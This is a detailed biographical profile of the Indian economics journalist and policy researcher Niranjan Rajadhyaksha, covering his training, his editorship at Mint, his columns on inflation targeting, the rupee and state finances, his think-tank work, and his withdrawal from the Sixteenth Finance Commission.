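# Niranjan Rajadhyaksha: economics journalist, Mint editor and policy researcher

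## Who is Niranjan Rajadhyaksha, and how did he become an economics journalist?

Niranjan Rajadhyaksha is an Indian economics journalist and policy researcher who has lived in Mumbai for almost his whole life. He was executive editor of Mint, an Indian business daily launched in 2007, and still writes columns for it. He is now executive director for research and strategy at Artha Global, a policy research and consulting organisation. He writes mostly about the macroeconomic policies of the Reserve Bank of India (the country's central bank) and the finance ministry on inflation, budgets and growth. Artificial intelligence is a recent and fairly small part of his output.

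He began by teaching economics to undergraduates for two years. After a short spell at a small consulting firm, he joined the magazine Business World in 1990, then moved to Mint in 2006, before its first issue. He left Mint in about 2017, judging by his remark in June 2024 that he had been away for close to seven years. He then became research director and senior fellow at the IDFC Institute, an Indian policy think tank, and later joined Artha Global. Artha Global's official biography, *Dr. Niranjan Rajadhyaksha*, lists the posts in this order. A contributor profile at Ideas for India, an economics website, dates from between his time at Mint and Artha Global, and describes him as working at the institute after leaving Mint.

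Artha Global credits him with writing Mint's daily editorials and a column called Café Economics. A Mint editorial from his years there may well be his work, but editorials are unsigned and give the newspaper's opinion, so only the signed columns can safely be taken as his personal view.

### From architecture to economics

Most of what Rajadhyaksha has made public about his early life comes from a 2024 interview of nearly four hours with the writer Amit Varma, on episode 388 of Varma's podcast *The Seen and the Unseen*. Rajadhyaksha was close to sixty at the time, and he is vague about dates.

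He had decided to be an architect by his seventh or eighth year of school, so he chose the science stream at Elphinstone College in Mumbai, which meant physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology. At the admissions counter, a professor who heard his plan asked whether he would like to replace biology with economics, an option the college was offering for the first time that year. He had no idea what economics was, but he agreed when he learned that it had no laboratory hours and worked out how much time he would save.

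He got little from the teaching in those first two years and more from the city. He walked to the station every day past poverty he had not seen as a schoolboy, and the Bombay textile strike, which began in January 1982 and emptied the cotton mills, was under way. Economics helped him make sense of what he saw, and by the middle of his second year he had dropped architecture. His parents, the Marathi writers M.V. and Vijaya Rajadhyaksha, had brought him up in a house full of books, to which he traces his interest in ideas. His father noticed the new enthusiasm and gave him John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Age of Uncertainty*, a popular history of economic thought that accompanied a BBC television series, and an abridged edition of *Asian Drama*, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal's long study of why South Asia was poor. For a seventeen-year-old, the two books were a good introduction to economics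 as an argument about real places, and he has kept a taste for economic history ever since.

He stayed at Elphinstone for his first degree, taking statistics alongside economics. A professor suggested that he apply to one of the Indian Institutes of Management, the country's leading business schools. He refused and went on to a master's at the University of Bombay's economics department, then known as the Bombay School of Economics.

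The department had a reputation for dissent. In the 1950s, the planners under Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, had put heavy industry first, reasoning that a country that makes its own steel and machines can later make everything else. Two Bombay economists, C.N. Vakil and P.R. Brahmananda, argued that a plan should first raise the output of "wage goods", mainly food and cloth. A labourer who leaves an overcrowded farm for a building site spends most of his wages on these goods. If the country produces too little of them, prices rise and the hiring has to stop, however much steel there is. Brahmananda still headed the department in Rajadhyaksha's first year and retired in his second.

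Rajadhyaksha recalls a syllabus that covered several schools of thought, with readings from Keynes, Marx, Milton Friedman, Joan Robinson, Piero Sraffa and Michał Kalecki, along with game theory. He gives most of the credit for becoming an economist to Manohar Rao, Ajit Karnik and Abhay Pethe, three teachers then in their thirties. Pethe, who had first trained as a mathematician, taught him to treat economics as a system of thought and supervised his doctorate many years later. Rajadhyaksha's first piece of applied statistics, done for these teachers, was about cricket. A published ranking of the most effective batsmen of the previous fifty years had left Sunil Gavaskar out of the top ten, and the department set out to prove it wrong. He told The Seen and the Unseen that he thought they had succeeded but could not remember.

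Although he had studied a wide syllabus, Rajadhyaksha says he still favoured easy answers for at least ten years after his master's. Students pick a label such as Marxist or Keynesian, he says, partly to join the coolest group in the department. He grew more cautious as he noticed how much the great economists had changed their own minds. Keynes's *Treatise on Money* and *General Theory*, for example, differ a good deal, though they came out only about six years apart.

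### Teaching, and leaving it

Few employers in Mumbai hired economists at the time, and investment banks did not yet hire many. The main options were the Reserve Bank, the Tata group's economics department, a young data firm called the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy, the universities and the financial press. Rajadhyaksha chose the universities and taught undergraduates for two years. He does not give the years, and the Centre for Civil Society's *Niranjan Rajadhyaksha*, a short biography from a Delhi think tank on whose board he sits, says only that he taught "for some time". Counting back from 1990 puts his teaching in the late 1980s.

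He left teaching by choice. He liked it but could not see himself doing it permanently, and he wanted work that combined economics with writing. He next joined a consulting firm, and says there is not much to tell about it. He has taught on and off since then, and when he grew restless at Mint, he considered returning to academia, among other options.

### Business World

Rajadhyaksha joined Business World, then a fortnightly, a year before the reforms of 1991, when a balance of payments crisis pushed the government to dismantle much of its control over industry and trade. The politics played out in Delhi, but Rajadhyaksha thinks people underrate what happened in Mumbai, where the Reserve Bank opened up the banking sector, let the market set the value of the rupee and freed the exchange of currency for trade. He ran the magazine's finance section and covered the Reserve Bank.

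The trade he had joined was small and had few settled rules. Reporters commonly accepted gifts from companies after press conferences. He likes to believe he did not, but admits that he saw nothing wrong with it then. He learned his methods largely from T.N. Ninan, his editor for part of the time, who had come from India Today, a news magazine with firmer professional habits. Ninan wanted stories to have solid sourcing, a clear structure and data.

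There were so few financial journalists that Rajadhyaksha could reach a chief executive's assistant by phone, often the chief executive, and with luck the governor of the Reserve Bank. Data was harder to get. To write about a company, he had to collect five years of balance sheets and do the sums himself, and for a story on inflation he took the money supply figures from the Reserve Bank's weekly statistical supplement. He now sees that tedious work as an advantage because it taught him to read the figures.

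Rajadhyaksha's training proved useful in April 1998, when he spotted a sign that the Reserve Bank was about to change its policy. The bank had been following monetary targeting, in which a central bank chooses a growth rate for the money supply and expects inflation to follow from it. If output grows by 6% a year, the bank wants 5% inflation, and people hold money in a steady proportion to their spending, the money supply can grow by about 11%. But if new financial products lead people to hold less money for the same spending, 11% growth pushes inflation above the target. The method therefore depends on a stable demand for money. Bimal Jalan, the new governor, had just issued his first big policy statement, and Rajadhyaksha noticed a single paragraph in it about that stability. He asked Jalan the same evening whether the bank was about to give up monetary targeting. It was, and Jalan was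 pleased that somebody had noticed.

Rajadhyaksha says that knowing some theory gave him a framework and signalled to officials that talking to him was not a waste of their time. He adds that many friends did well in financial journalism without such a degree.

Rajadhyaksha distinguishes the science of economics, which he learned at university, from its art, which he learned elsewhere: knowing which principle to apply, where, and under what political constraints. One example came during a bad week for the rupee, when a Reserve Bank governor, whom he does not name, called ten or twelve journalists to an off-the-record briefing. Afterwards, Rajadhyaksha asked him whether he had run out of options. The governor smiled and told him that "the sovereign is never out of options", then steadied the currency with unconventional measures. Rajadhyaksha names two officials as his main teachers in this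 art: Y.V. Reddy, who later became governor of the Reserve Bank, and Vijay Kelkar, an economist and senior policymaker whom he has known since 1999.

He was promoted quickly, and by the age of thirty he was running a large team. He attributes this to a shortage of people for senior jobs in the late 1990s, when new magazines, newspapers and television channels appeared, Reuters and Bloomberg expanded, and several journalists of his age went abroad. In 1998 he held a Jefferson Fellowship, a programme for working journalists at the East-West Center in Hawaii. His last post at Business World was deputy editor.

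Journalism also suited his temperament. He calls himself a bystander, a word he takes from the management writer Peter Drucker's memoirs, and he is fond of Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who can judge events because he stands apart from them. Officials have responded to this detachment in different ways. Some tell him to keep writing what ought to happen and leave the politics to them. Others complain that he prescribes ideal policies and ignores the constraints on the people who must carry them out. That would be a real fault in a policy adviser, which he later became.

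### *The Rise of India*

His one book, *The Rise of India*, came out as he was changing jobs. John Wiley & Sons published the 176-page book from Singapore in 2007, though one bookseller dates it to December 2006. Its author note describes him as deputy editor of Business World, but by February 2007 he was editing the opinion page at Mint.

The book starts by contrasting two periods of reform. A small group of liberal technocrats in the government pushed through the changes of 1991, but Rajadhyaksha argues that the pressure for change has since come from below. He expects six transitions to drive the economy over the following decades: in policy, demography, telecommunications, globalisation, consumer behaviour and financial markets. Any of them could be stopped, and each creates problems that government and civil society will have to handle.

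The most distinctive part is his argument that India's poverty has more to do with unproductive employment than with unemployment. A blog post under the same title, *The Rise of India* (2007), summarises an excerpt, put online by the Wharton business school, in which he makes it. According to figures in the post, farming produced barely a quarter of India's output but employed about 60% of its workers, so a worker outside farming produced on average about four and a half times as much as one on a farm. Vakil and Brahmananda had worried about farm workers like these fifty years earlier.

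Growth had picked up. Average incomes rose by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 1980, a rate at which they double in about 58 years, and by more than 4% a year after 1991, a rate at which they double in under 18. But growth was creating fewer jobs. Ifzal Ali, then chief economist of the Asian Development Bank, estimated that one unit of growth produced 0.384 jobs in the 1980s and 0.312 in the 1990s, a drop of almost a fifth. Other figures are evidence against general rural misery. Farming made up less than half of the rural economy, and the share of rural households in permanent houses rose from 30% to 41% between the 1991 and 2001 censuses.

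The claim about pressure from below has held up less well than the one about jobs, and Rajadhyaksha seems to have changed his mind about it. In 2024 he said on The Seen and the Unseen that politicians are the entrepreneurs of reform, who take the risk before they know whether there is any demand. His example was the farm laws of 2020, which loosened the rules on where farmers could sell their crops. In that case the pressure from below was against reform. Farmers protested for a year, and the government repealed the laws.

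The praise printed with *The Rise of India* consists of endorsements, which are weaker evidence than reviews. Nandan Nilekani, then chief executive of the software company Infosys, concluded from the book that India needed more reform. Parth Shah, president of the Centre for Civil Society, who like Nilekani already supported liberalisation, called it more comprehensive and lucid than the academic books on the subject.

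Rajadhyaksha has never turned his columns into a book, because he considers them written for the moment. In 2024 he was working on a history of modern Indian economic ideas, prompted by how little even economics students know of their predecessors. One of his examples is B.S. Minhas, whom few Indian students have heard of. Minhas drew on his doctoral thesis for a famous paper he wrote with Hollis Chenery and the future Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, then went home to work for the Indian government.

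## What did he do at Mint, and what do his columns argue?

Rajadhyaksha first met Raju Narisetti, the founder of Mint, in a small restaurant in Mahim, Mumbai. Narisetti told him that he did not want to start another "pink paper", as India's business dailies are called for their pink newsprint, saying the existing ones were good and already served that market. Narisetti had edited the European edition of The Wall Street Journal, according to the Online News Association's short biography *Raju Narisetti*, and his partner Sukumar Ranganathan came from the magazine Business Today. They wanted a smaller, more analytical paper for readers who had already seen the news on a screen. Rajadhyaksha told The Seen and the Unseen that when somebody pitched the latest inflation figure for the front page, Narisetti would ask why, since everyone who cared would know it by morning.

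The two men also gave Mint the written rules that Rajadhyaksha had lacked in his early years as a reporter. A story that relied on unnamed sources needed confirmation from at least two separate institutions, and the reporter had to tell readers why nobody would speak on the record. A story about a merger had to quote someone outside the deal, such as a business school professor.

### Running the opinion pages

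At Mint, Rajadhyaksha first ran the opinion section. Narisetti kept it separate from the news operation, on the American model, so Rajadhyaksha did not answer to him from day to day. Rajadhyaksha thought the same small circle of people filled the opinion pages of other papers, so he looked for writers among bloggers and in his unsolicited email. The economist Sajjid Chinoy published his first newspaper writing in Mint. Shruti Rajagopalan, another economist, started writing there at 23. Rajadhyaksha also took on Nitin Pai, then a blogger, and gave Amit Varma, the future host of The Seen and the Unseen, a weekly column.

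He thought readers would read about difficult subjects, and at least one article supports this. The economist Rohit Lamba's profile of Dilip Abreu, a game theorist few readers had heard of, became one of Mint's most-read opinion pieces.

As an editor, Rajadhyaksha tried to leave little trace in other people's writing. He says that an editor's first instinct is to rewrite, and that he gave this up many years ago. His model is Ram Patwardhan, who edited a Marathi literary magazine and once told Rajadhyaksha's mother to tear up a story and let the idea rest for six months. She tore it up in his office and came back with a completely different story on the same theme, which became one of her most celebrated. Varma, a friend and admirer whose column Rajadhyaksha edited, cannot remember him cutting anything from it or steering him off a subject.

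After working in Mint's opinion section, Rajadhyaksha became managing editor and worked on the news side, then ran features for a while and later helped launch the paper's data journalism unit, Plain Facts. The unit dates to 2014, according to *Pramit Bhattacharya*, the Carnegie Endowment's profile of the journalist who became Mint's data editor. Rajadhyaksha's biographies at Artha Global and Ideas for India give his title as executive editor, but not the date he got it. He left in about 2017 and was at the IDFC Institute by May 2019, when Ideas for India listed that as his post.

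He won most of his prizes while at Mint. The Society of Publishers in Asia gave him its award for excellence in opinion writing in 2010 and 2011. He won a Ramnath Goenka Award, one of Indian journalism's main prizes, in 2012. In 2017 he received the B.R. Shenoy Award for Economics, named after an economist who, like Vakil and Brahmananda, dissented from the planning of the 1950s.

### The outsider's view

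For some years Rajadhyaksha also wrote a column called Impartial Spectator in Mint Lounge, the paper's weekend magazine. He uses Adam Smith's idea of the impartial spectator to answer people who say that a writer on policy should have "skin in the game", or something to lose if the advice is bad, though he can see their point. His picture of the bystander comes from a story in Peter Drucker's memoir. As Rajadhyaksha retells it, the young Drucker won the honour of carrying his school's flag in a parade in Vienna, decided halfway through that this was not for him, handed the flag to someone else and went to stand with the crowd.

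Some officials complain that he ignores their constraints, while others want him to be more detached and leave the politics to them. He takes a position between the two, citing the economist Avinash Dixit's remark that the second best is actually the best. A first-best policy is right for a world of perfect competition and perfect information, while a second-best policy is the best available when some obstacles can't be removed. For example, a finance minister who cannot collect income tax from millions of small traders may do better with a tax on goods that an economist would reject in theory. Rajadhyaksha says he tries to take the messy world into account, but likes to "push the envelope every now and then".

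Dixit once sorted researchers into marathon runners, who spend a career on one question; middle-distance runners, who move on after about five years; and sprinters. Rajadhyaksha calls himself a sprinter, happy to take up a new subject every fortnight, though he has returned to a few subjects repeatedly.

### Inflation and the Reserve Bank

In 1998, when Rajadhyaksha noticed the Reserve Bank giving up its money supply target, the bank had no formal inflation target. It got one in May 2016. The Reserve Bank says the amended law requires it to keep consumer price inflation at 4%, with a tolerance of two percentage points either side, "while keeping in mind the objective of growth". The bank forecasts inflation and raises or lowers interest rates when the forecast differs from the target. Rajadhyaksha thinks Arun Jaitley, then finance minister, found inflation targeting attractive because India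 had just been through a large surge in prices.

Nine years later, Rajadhyaksha (2025) judged in *Inflation targeting*, a Mint column, that the system had served India well. He argued that Indian inflation used to run well above the world's, and above that of comparable Asian countries, but that the gap has narrowed. He added that jumps in the price of something like food have generally not spread to other prices.

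The first is only suggestive, because other things changed too. Rajadhyaksha himself says that the Indian economy is completely different with oil at $50 a barrel than with oil at $150. Comparing India with its neighbours removes part of the problem, since they also buy oil, though some depend on it more than others.

The second is better evidence because it concerns how the policy is supposed to work. Suppose vegetable prices rise 20% after a bad monsoon. If workers expect all other prices to follow, they ask for higher wages, employers raise their own prices to pay them, and the expectation comes true. If workers trust the Reserve Bank to bring inflation back to 4%, they don't ask for higher wages. The bank can't increase the supply of vegetables, but it can keep one bad season from causing general inflation.

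This partly answers an objection from the veteran columnist Swaminathan Aiyar in Swaminomics' *Reserve Bank should not focus on inflation targeting alone, events show*. After 55 years of covering the economy, Aiyar doubts that the Reserve Bank can control prices at all. He argues that its tools are too limited, and that even Western central banks fail so often that their successes may be luck. Rajadhyaksha's argument depends only on people believing in the target, but nobody measures that belief very well. An economist writing in Business Standard in August 2026 noted that the surveys ask households about the "inflation rate", a term many may not understand, and called for data on what firms expect.

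That economist wanted better forecasts without reopening the framework, which is close to Rajadhyaksha's view. His column asked for better data, an updated forecasting model and tighter control of government borrowing. He included borrowing because a government that borrows to spend adds to demand, and the Reserve Bank then has to keep interest rates higher to hold prices down. *Inflation Targeting*, from the Delhi research institute NCAER, also argues for small changes, such as giving food a lower weight in the price index, and says that no country has ever adopted an inflation target and then dropped it.

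Ashima Goyal (2025), a former member of the committee that sets the Reserve Bank's interest rate, warns in *Inflation Targeting Needs Flexibility, Not Unanimity* of groupthink among people who would keep the target as it is or make it stricter. Rajadhyaksha does not quite fit that description. In another Mint column, which Artha Global lists, he saw "some scope for a discussion" of a higher target because prices around the world had become less stable, though he warned against changing it in haste. The government renewed the 4% target and the band in March 2026 for another five years, according to *Inflation Targeting in India*, a speech by Poonam Gupta (2026) in the Reserve Bank's bulletin.

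### The rupee as a price

Rajadhyaksha responded to the rupee's fall in the summer of 2013 with a column about B.R. Ambedkar, who had arrived in New York a hundred years earlier to study economics at Columbia University. Indians know Ambedkar for his opposition to caste and his leading role in shaping the constitution, but few know that he wrote his London doctorate on the rupee. An excerpt from the column survives in IndiaSpend's *Ambedkar, rupee and our current troubles*, and *Problem of Rupee* (2013), a blog post, reproduces nearly all of it without naming Rajadhyaksha. Firstpost credits him for its account of the thesis.

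Ambedkar studied a dispute over who gained from the exchange rate. Indian businessmen said the colonial government was keeping the rupee overvalued to help British exporters, and the Congress party backed their demand for a devaluation. Ambedkar told a royal commission that it faced two separate questions, whether to stabilise the rupee and at what rate. Rajadhyaksha thought the Reserve Bank faced the same two questions in 2013.

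Ambedkar argued for a limited devaluation, which would help business without hurting wage earners too badly. Businessmen had come to believe that a cheap rupee enriched the whole nation, but Ambedkar replied that it was "a gain from one class at the cost of another class in the country". For example, if the dollar goes from 50 rupees to 60, a mill that sells $100 of cloth abroad receives 6,000 rupees instead of 5,000. But imports also cost more, and if prices in general rise by 10%, a worker on a fixed wage can buy about 9% less.

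Rajadhyaksha drew four lessons for 2013: depreciation has benefits in an open economy, some people lose from it, a stable rupee depends on stable prices at home, and rules are safer than official discretion. He did not accept all of Ambedkar's views. Ambedkar wanted a gold standard, under which a currency has a fixed value in gold, and Rajadhyaksha called him very much an economist of his time. The claim that one class's gain is another's loss is also too strong if a cheaper rupee leads idle mills to reopen, since the country then produces more.

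Rajadhyaksha returned to the subject in a mid-2026 Mint column, this time focusing on politics. According to his employer's summary, he argues that economics alone cannot explain how emerging economies manage their currencies, because central banks also weigh political realities, and that people should see an exchange rate as a price that adjusts to conditions, not a measure of national strength. A government that treats a falling rupee as a humiliation will press the central bank to defend it, which uses up foreign currency reserves or requires higher interest rates. In October 2026, a columnist made much the same case in Hindustan Times' *Terms of Trade*, calling the exchange rate a false emblem of national pride that gets in the way of the national interest.

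Nandy and Sur argue the other side in *RBI Must Prevent Disorderly Rupee Volatility*. Much of Indian manufacturing has to import before it can export, they say, so a weaker rupee raises the costs of the firms it should help. They are right that this shrinks the benefit. If the mill in the example imports $40 of cotton and dye, it gains on only $60 of its sales. The mill still gains, however. The firms that lose are those that import their materials and sell at home.

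Nandy and Sur's example of gold is less convincing. Gold imports rose 24.1% in value, to $71.98 billion, while the quantity fell from 757 tonnes to 721, and they blame the weaker rupee for the larger bill. But those figures are in dollars, so they imply that the dollar price of gold rose about 30%, which has nothing to do with the rupee. Nandy and Sur do not name Rajadhyaksha, and their disagreement with him may be narrower than it looks, since a central bank can let the exchange rate move and still intervene during a panic.

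### Budgets and the states

He also favours rules for public borrowing. In the mid-2000s India's states began to pass laws capping their deficits, usually at 3% of state output. According to the World Bank's *Beyond the 3 Percent Fiscal Deficit Rule*, the caps worked while growth was strong, and by the early 2010s state finances were much better than a decade earlier.

In a recent Mint column on the federal bargain, listed by Artha Global, Rajadhyaksha complains that the states' combined deficit hides large differences between them. If two states of equal size run deficits of 1% and 5%, their average is 3%, which looks fine even though one of them may be heading for trouble. He wants the system to give states a reason to manage their money better, which a ceiling alone does not do for a state already well below it.

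He does not simply want the states to spend less. Rajadhyaksha, in *From PDS to police the state has to find better ways to*, ally with its citizens, another Mint column, asks for a better balance between the three tiers of government (national, state and local) and for tax reform, so that India can afford to spend more in the coming decades. (PDS is the public distribution system, which sells subsidised food.)

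He is more cautious about new promises. Before the 2019 election the Congress party proposed NYAY, a minimum income for poor families, and he wrote for Ideas for India that its cost gave ample reason to worry. He also starts with the arithmetic when he reads annual budgets. He and Sharmadha Srinivasan approved of the growth assumption in the 2021–22 budget as realistic. The assumption matters because tax revenue rises with the money value of output, so a finance minister who assumes 14% growth and gets 10% will collect less than planned and have to borrow the difference.

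One of his most useful pieces on state finance may be an explainer that most Mint readers never saw. He wrote it in Marathi for the newspaper Loksatta when several states were debating a return to the old pension scheme, which pays retired officials out of current taxes. It set out Maharashtra's pension bill and tax revenue without taking a side. He told The Seen and the Unseen that the demand for this kind of information surprised him, and that writing for Mint is sometimes preaching to the converted.

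### An old argument about growth

Rajadhyaksha uses economic history partly to explain why people believe what they do. He suggests that Germans fear inflation more than other Europeans because they remember the hyperinflation of the 1920s, and that American economists who grew up in the Depression cared especially about jobs. He also thinks old debates can be worth reopening. In *A look back at earlier debate may guide our economy ahead*, he revisits a 1970s debate among Indian economists over why industry had slowed. Artha Global dates the column to 13 February 2025, but it gives the same date to a batch of older articles, so Mint probably ran it earlier.

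He argued that the economy had lost momentum again and that parts of the old debate needed "a fresh airing". Some of the items he listed concern demand. If most people earn little, factories soon run out of customers at home, and if the government also cuts its investment, they lose another buyer. Other items concern supply, such as how much output Indian industry gets from each rupee of capital. A government that blames weak demand will spend more or redistribute income, while one that blames inefficiency will remove controls and let in competition. The reforms of 1991 took the second approach, and in 2018 Rajadhyaksha paid tribute to T.N. Srinivasan, one of the economists who had prepared the ground for them.

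The parallel is loose, because the India of the 1970s was nearly closed to trade and a factory today can look for customers abroad. But he has raised a similar worry in his columns for about ten years. He asks whether a richer India will look like East Asia, where growth created enough jobs for most people to benefit, or like Latin America, where it did not. He explained his reasoning on The Seen and the Unseen. Since independence, shortages of food, savings and foreign currency have each held India back, and each has eased. The last shortage is energy, which cheap renewable power may solve. After that, India will struggle to find buyers for everything it can make, because people without decent jobs do not buy much. The government would then have to support them through welfare, which it can afford only up to a point.

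He is still optimistic about India's growth, which has averaged between 6.3% and 6.5% a year since about 1980. He notes that countries tend to slow down when income per person reaches about $15,000 at international prices. India was at about $9,000 when he spoke in 2024, and would reach $15,000 in ten or eleven years if income per person grew 5% a year. He was gloomier about jobs, and said that India seemed to be heading towards Latin America.

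## How did he move from a newspaper to policy research?

Rajadhyaksha left Mint by choice. He told The Seen and the Unseen that he was restless, and that he had a wonderful working relationship with Sukumar Ranganathan, the paper's editor in his later years there. He had rarely changed employers but had often changed jobs within a company, and he wanted something new again. He had just finished a doctorate and was drawn to policy research, and the IDFC Institute was in Mumbai and run by a close friend, Reuben Abraham. He had no larger plan, and says he has always taken whatever job looked interesting at the time.

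Ranganathan's departure helps to date Rajadhyaksha's move. Ranganathan had already gone to Hindustan Times, a paper in the same group, when Rajadhyaksha was thinking about leaving. Newslaundry's *Vinay Kamat to take over from Sukumar Ranganathan as new editor* (2017) reported the change in December 2017. If Ranganathan had only just gone, Rajadhyaksha left at the end of 2017 or early in 2018, a little later than his own rough count of the years suggests.

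### Two projects

The IDFC Institute called itself a "think/do tank", meaning it did research and then tried to help governments act on it. It belonged to the foundation of IDFC, an Indian financial group, but outside donors paid for some of its work. It set up a network of research institutions on data governance with money from the investor Omidyar Network India (*Digital Society*). The Rockefeller Foundation's *IDFC Foundation* lists a $750,000 grant for the institute to study how data and technology could improve public services.

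As research director, Rajadhyaksha set the direction of the research, according to Ideas for India's *Contributor* profile. Other people did much of the fieldwork, so it is hard to say which findings are his. He says he was "technically the lead investigator" on a project in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, but that M.R. Sharan and Chinmaya Kumar, who were in the state capital, Patna, did most of the work.

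Bihar had passed a law that guaranteed citizens a hearing if they complained that the state had failed to deliver a service. Few people used it, and the chief minister's office wanted to know why. Sharan and Kumar found that some people had never heard of the law, while others lived on daily wages and could not give up a day's pay to visit a government office. The researchers considered bringing the office to the villages or playing people a recorded message from the chief minister. Rajadhyaksha says the project involved much work in the style of randomised trials, in which researchers try a measure on a randomly chosen group and compare them with everyone else, but he does not give the results.

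He was more interested in another finding, that ward members, who represent small areas on village councils, were using the law to press their constituents' complaints. This makes sense given what it costs to complain. Suppose a broken hand pump serves fifty households, and a hearing costs a labourer 300 rupees in lost wages. If a working pump is worth 100 rupees to each household, nobody will go alone, though the pump is worth 5,000 rupees to all of them together. A ward member can go once for everyone, so a count of the citizens who complain will understate how many people the law helps.

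The other project was a survey in Punjab during the pandemic, when vaccination was going slowly. Rajadhyaksha does not say whether the institute or its successor ran it. The survey found that people thought the vaccine was a treatment to take after catching Covid. The team took this to the state government, which agreed that it should redesign its publicity. The finding is useful because a government that blames fear of side effects will spend money on reassurance, which does nothing for people who are waiting until they fall ill. But Rajadhyaksha gives no figures and does not say whether vaccinations rose afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the delay the misunderstanding explains.

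He describes himself as a sceptic of "the RCT business", the fashion in development economics for randomised controlled trials. But he tells young economists to learn quantitative methods thoroughly, to find out how data was collected before running a regression on it, and to leave the office sometimes to see how people make choices.

### "But how will this happen?"

Rajadhyaksha calls this kind of work plumbing, and likes a question he attributes to the former prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee: "magar ye hoga kaise", or "but how will this happen?" As an editor he had mostly met senior policymakers, and had not thought much about what goes wrong in a district office or how hard some of the junior people there work. He grew up with what he calls the standard middle-class view that every politician and bureaucrat is useless, and says he has changed his mind substantially over the past twenty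 years.

This has made him more hopeful about reform than public choice theory would justify. Public choice economists assume that politicians and officials pursue their own interests like everybody else, and they tend to predict that groups who profit from the existing rules will block any change. Rajadhyaksha thinks the theory was a welcome correction to the naive belief that governments simply serve the public, but that its supporters overstate their case. He argues that an interest group does not know what will be good for it in twenty years, and that this uncertainty leaves room for new ideas, especially in a crisis. He borrows the point from James Buchanan, one of the founders of public choice theory.

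Uncertainty can also work against reform. A trader who cannot tell whether he will gain or lose from a new market may stop opposing it, but the same uncertainty may make a farmer who sells to a buyer he knows oppose it more strongly. Rajadhyaksha partly concedes this when he says that somebody living hand to mouth cannot take a risk on a promise that life will be better in five years. His argument therefore applies better to businesses that can wait than to the poor.

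He also thinks reform has become harder with each stage. In 1991 ministers could do a lot by executive decision, such as freeing gold imports. Electricity and telecommunications were more complicated, partly because the states had a say. Land and labour are harder still, and he expects states to loosen the rules gradually rather than in a single overhaul.

A policy researcher therefore needs patience. Rajadhyaksha's example is the goods and services tax, which replaced many central and state taxes. He dates the idea to 2002, and the tax took effect in 2017. Many people work on any reform over fifteen years, and he accepts, and seems content, that a think tank will get no credit for its part. Without that credit, outsiders have little way of checking whether the think tank made any difference.

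### From the IDFC Institute to Artha Global

The institute's leaders now run a new organisation, Artha Global. In its annual report for 2021–22, IDFC (2022) said it had almost finished winding up the institute as part of simplifying the group. Abraham, the institute's founder, became chief executive of Artha Global, according to its *Dr. Reuben Abraham*. Pritika Hingorani, who had spent ten years helping to build the institute, is now Artha Global's chief executive for India, according to its *Pritika Hingorani*. Rajadhyaksha moved to Artha Global with them.

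Legally, there are two companies. Artha Global itself is a British company that dates from November 2020, and Abraham joined its board in July 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ARTHA GLOBAL (13033733)*. The company has no share capital, and Endole's *Artha Global* lists five staff in the year to March 2025.

Artha-India Research Advisors Private Limited, a Mumbai company, dates from 25 October 2021, and Rajadhyaksha and Hingorani have been directors since then. Tofler's *Artha-India Research Advisors Private Limited*, which draws on Indian company records, classes it as the subsidiary of a foreign company but does not name the parent. The Mumbai company's registered office was on the same floor of the same building as the old institute.

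Artha Global is almost certainly the parent of Artha-India Research Advisors. The Indian company's staff policy, *Equal Opportunity and Diversity* (2026), is on Artha Global's website and gives employees an Artha Global email address for complaints. Abraham also sits on the Indian board as a nominee director, a director appointed by an investor or lender to look after its interests, according to Paperli's *Artha-India Research Advisors Private Limited* (2025). Artha Global's ownership is still an inference, because it isn't explicit in any of these records. For most purposes, readers can treat the two names as the same employer.

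Rajadhyaksha guides the research programmes at Artha Global, which sounds much like what he did before. The organisation has centres for subjects such as cities, public health, polling and access to justice. It mostly works directly with governments and sometimes places its own teams inside them, according to its *About Us* page.

This complicates his position as an outsider, which he values as a columnist. When he writes that the states should manage their money better, his employer could be advising one of them. The Bihar and Punjab projects had nothing to do with his main subjects in Mint, interest rates and the national budget, but readers of his columns should know what his employer does.

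### The doctorate and the advisory posts

His doctorate is from the Mumbai School of Economics and Public Policy, the later name of the department where he took his master's degree. He finished the doctorate while still at Mint, about three decades after he first studied in the department. His official biographies do not give its subject.

He also sat on the advisory committee for the fifth volume of the Reserve Bank's official history, according to Artha Global. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy wrote the book, which covers the years from 1997 to 2008. Rajadhyaksha had reported on part of that period, including the bank's move away from monetary targeting in 1998.

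Most of his other advisory work concerns teaching. He is on the academic board of the Meghnad Desai Academy of Economics in Mumbai, where he teaches on and off, and has helped plan economics courses at three other institutions in the city, including his old department.

He worries about the decline of public universities like the one that trained him. He thinks India needs more private universities and think tanks, but that they cannot make up for this decline because they mostly take students from the top of society, many of whom are going abroad anyway. He remembers a friend in the Mumbai department talking about Dalit students (from the castes once treated as untouchable) who came from central Maharashtra with poor preparation, took a master's degree and went on to a job at Citibank. The friend said that was when a teacher felt he had achieved something. Rajadhyaksha also wants better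 Indian journals. He complains that a few Western universities control the leading international ones.

### The Sixteenth Finance Commission

In early 2024 Rajadhyaksha came close to a job helping to settle how India's central government and its states share money, a question he had often written about. A Finance Commission makes recommendations on this every five years. The fifteenth had recommended giving the states 41% of the taxes that the centre must share. The government set up the sixteenth on 31 December 2023 under the economist Arvind Panagariya, to cover the five years from April 2026.

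A notification dated 30 January 2024 named Rajadhyaksha as one of three full-time members. The others were Ajay Narayan Jha and Annie George Mathew, both former senior officials. Soumya Kanti Ghosh, chief economic adviser at the State Bank of India, was to serve part-time. Some news reports date the appointments to 31 January.

The commission first met on 14 February, and accounts differ on whether Rajadhyaksha was there. The Secretariat's *Niranjan Rajadhyaksha Steps Down From 16th Finance Commission; Govt Eyes Replacement* says that all the members attended and that he resigned within a week. An agency report in Business Standard, *Artha Global's Rajadhyaksha expresses inability to join Finance Commission* (2024), cites officials who said he did not attend. The agency's account is probably more reliable, because The Secretariat gives no source.

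On 19 February the Finance Ministry announced that Rajadhyaksha had expressed his "inability to take up this responsibility due to unforeseen personal circumstances". It gave no further explanation. The wording suggests that he never started the job, so "withdrew" is more accurate than "resigned", the word in some reports, which implies that he had. An appointment and a term of office can begin on different days. When the government later gave the place to Manoj Panda, a former director of the Institute of Economic Growth in Delhi, his term was to run from the day he took charge, according to PSU Watch's *Govt appoints Manoj Panda as 16th Finance Commission member*.

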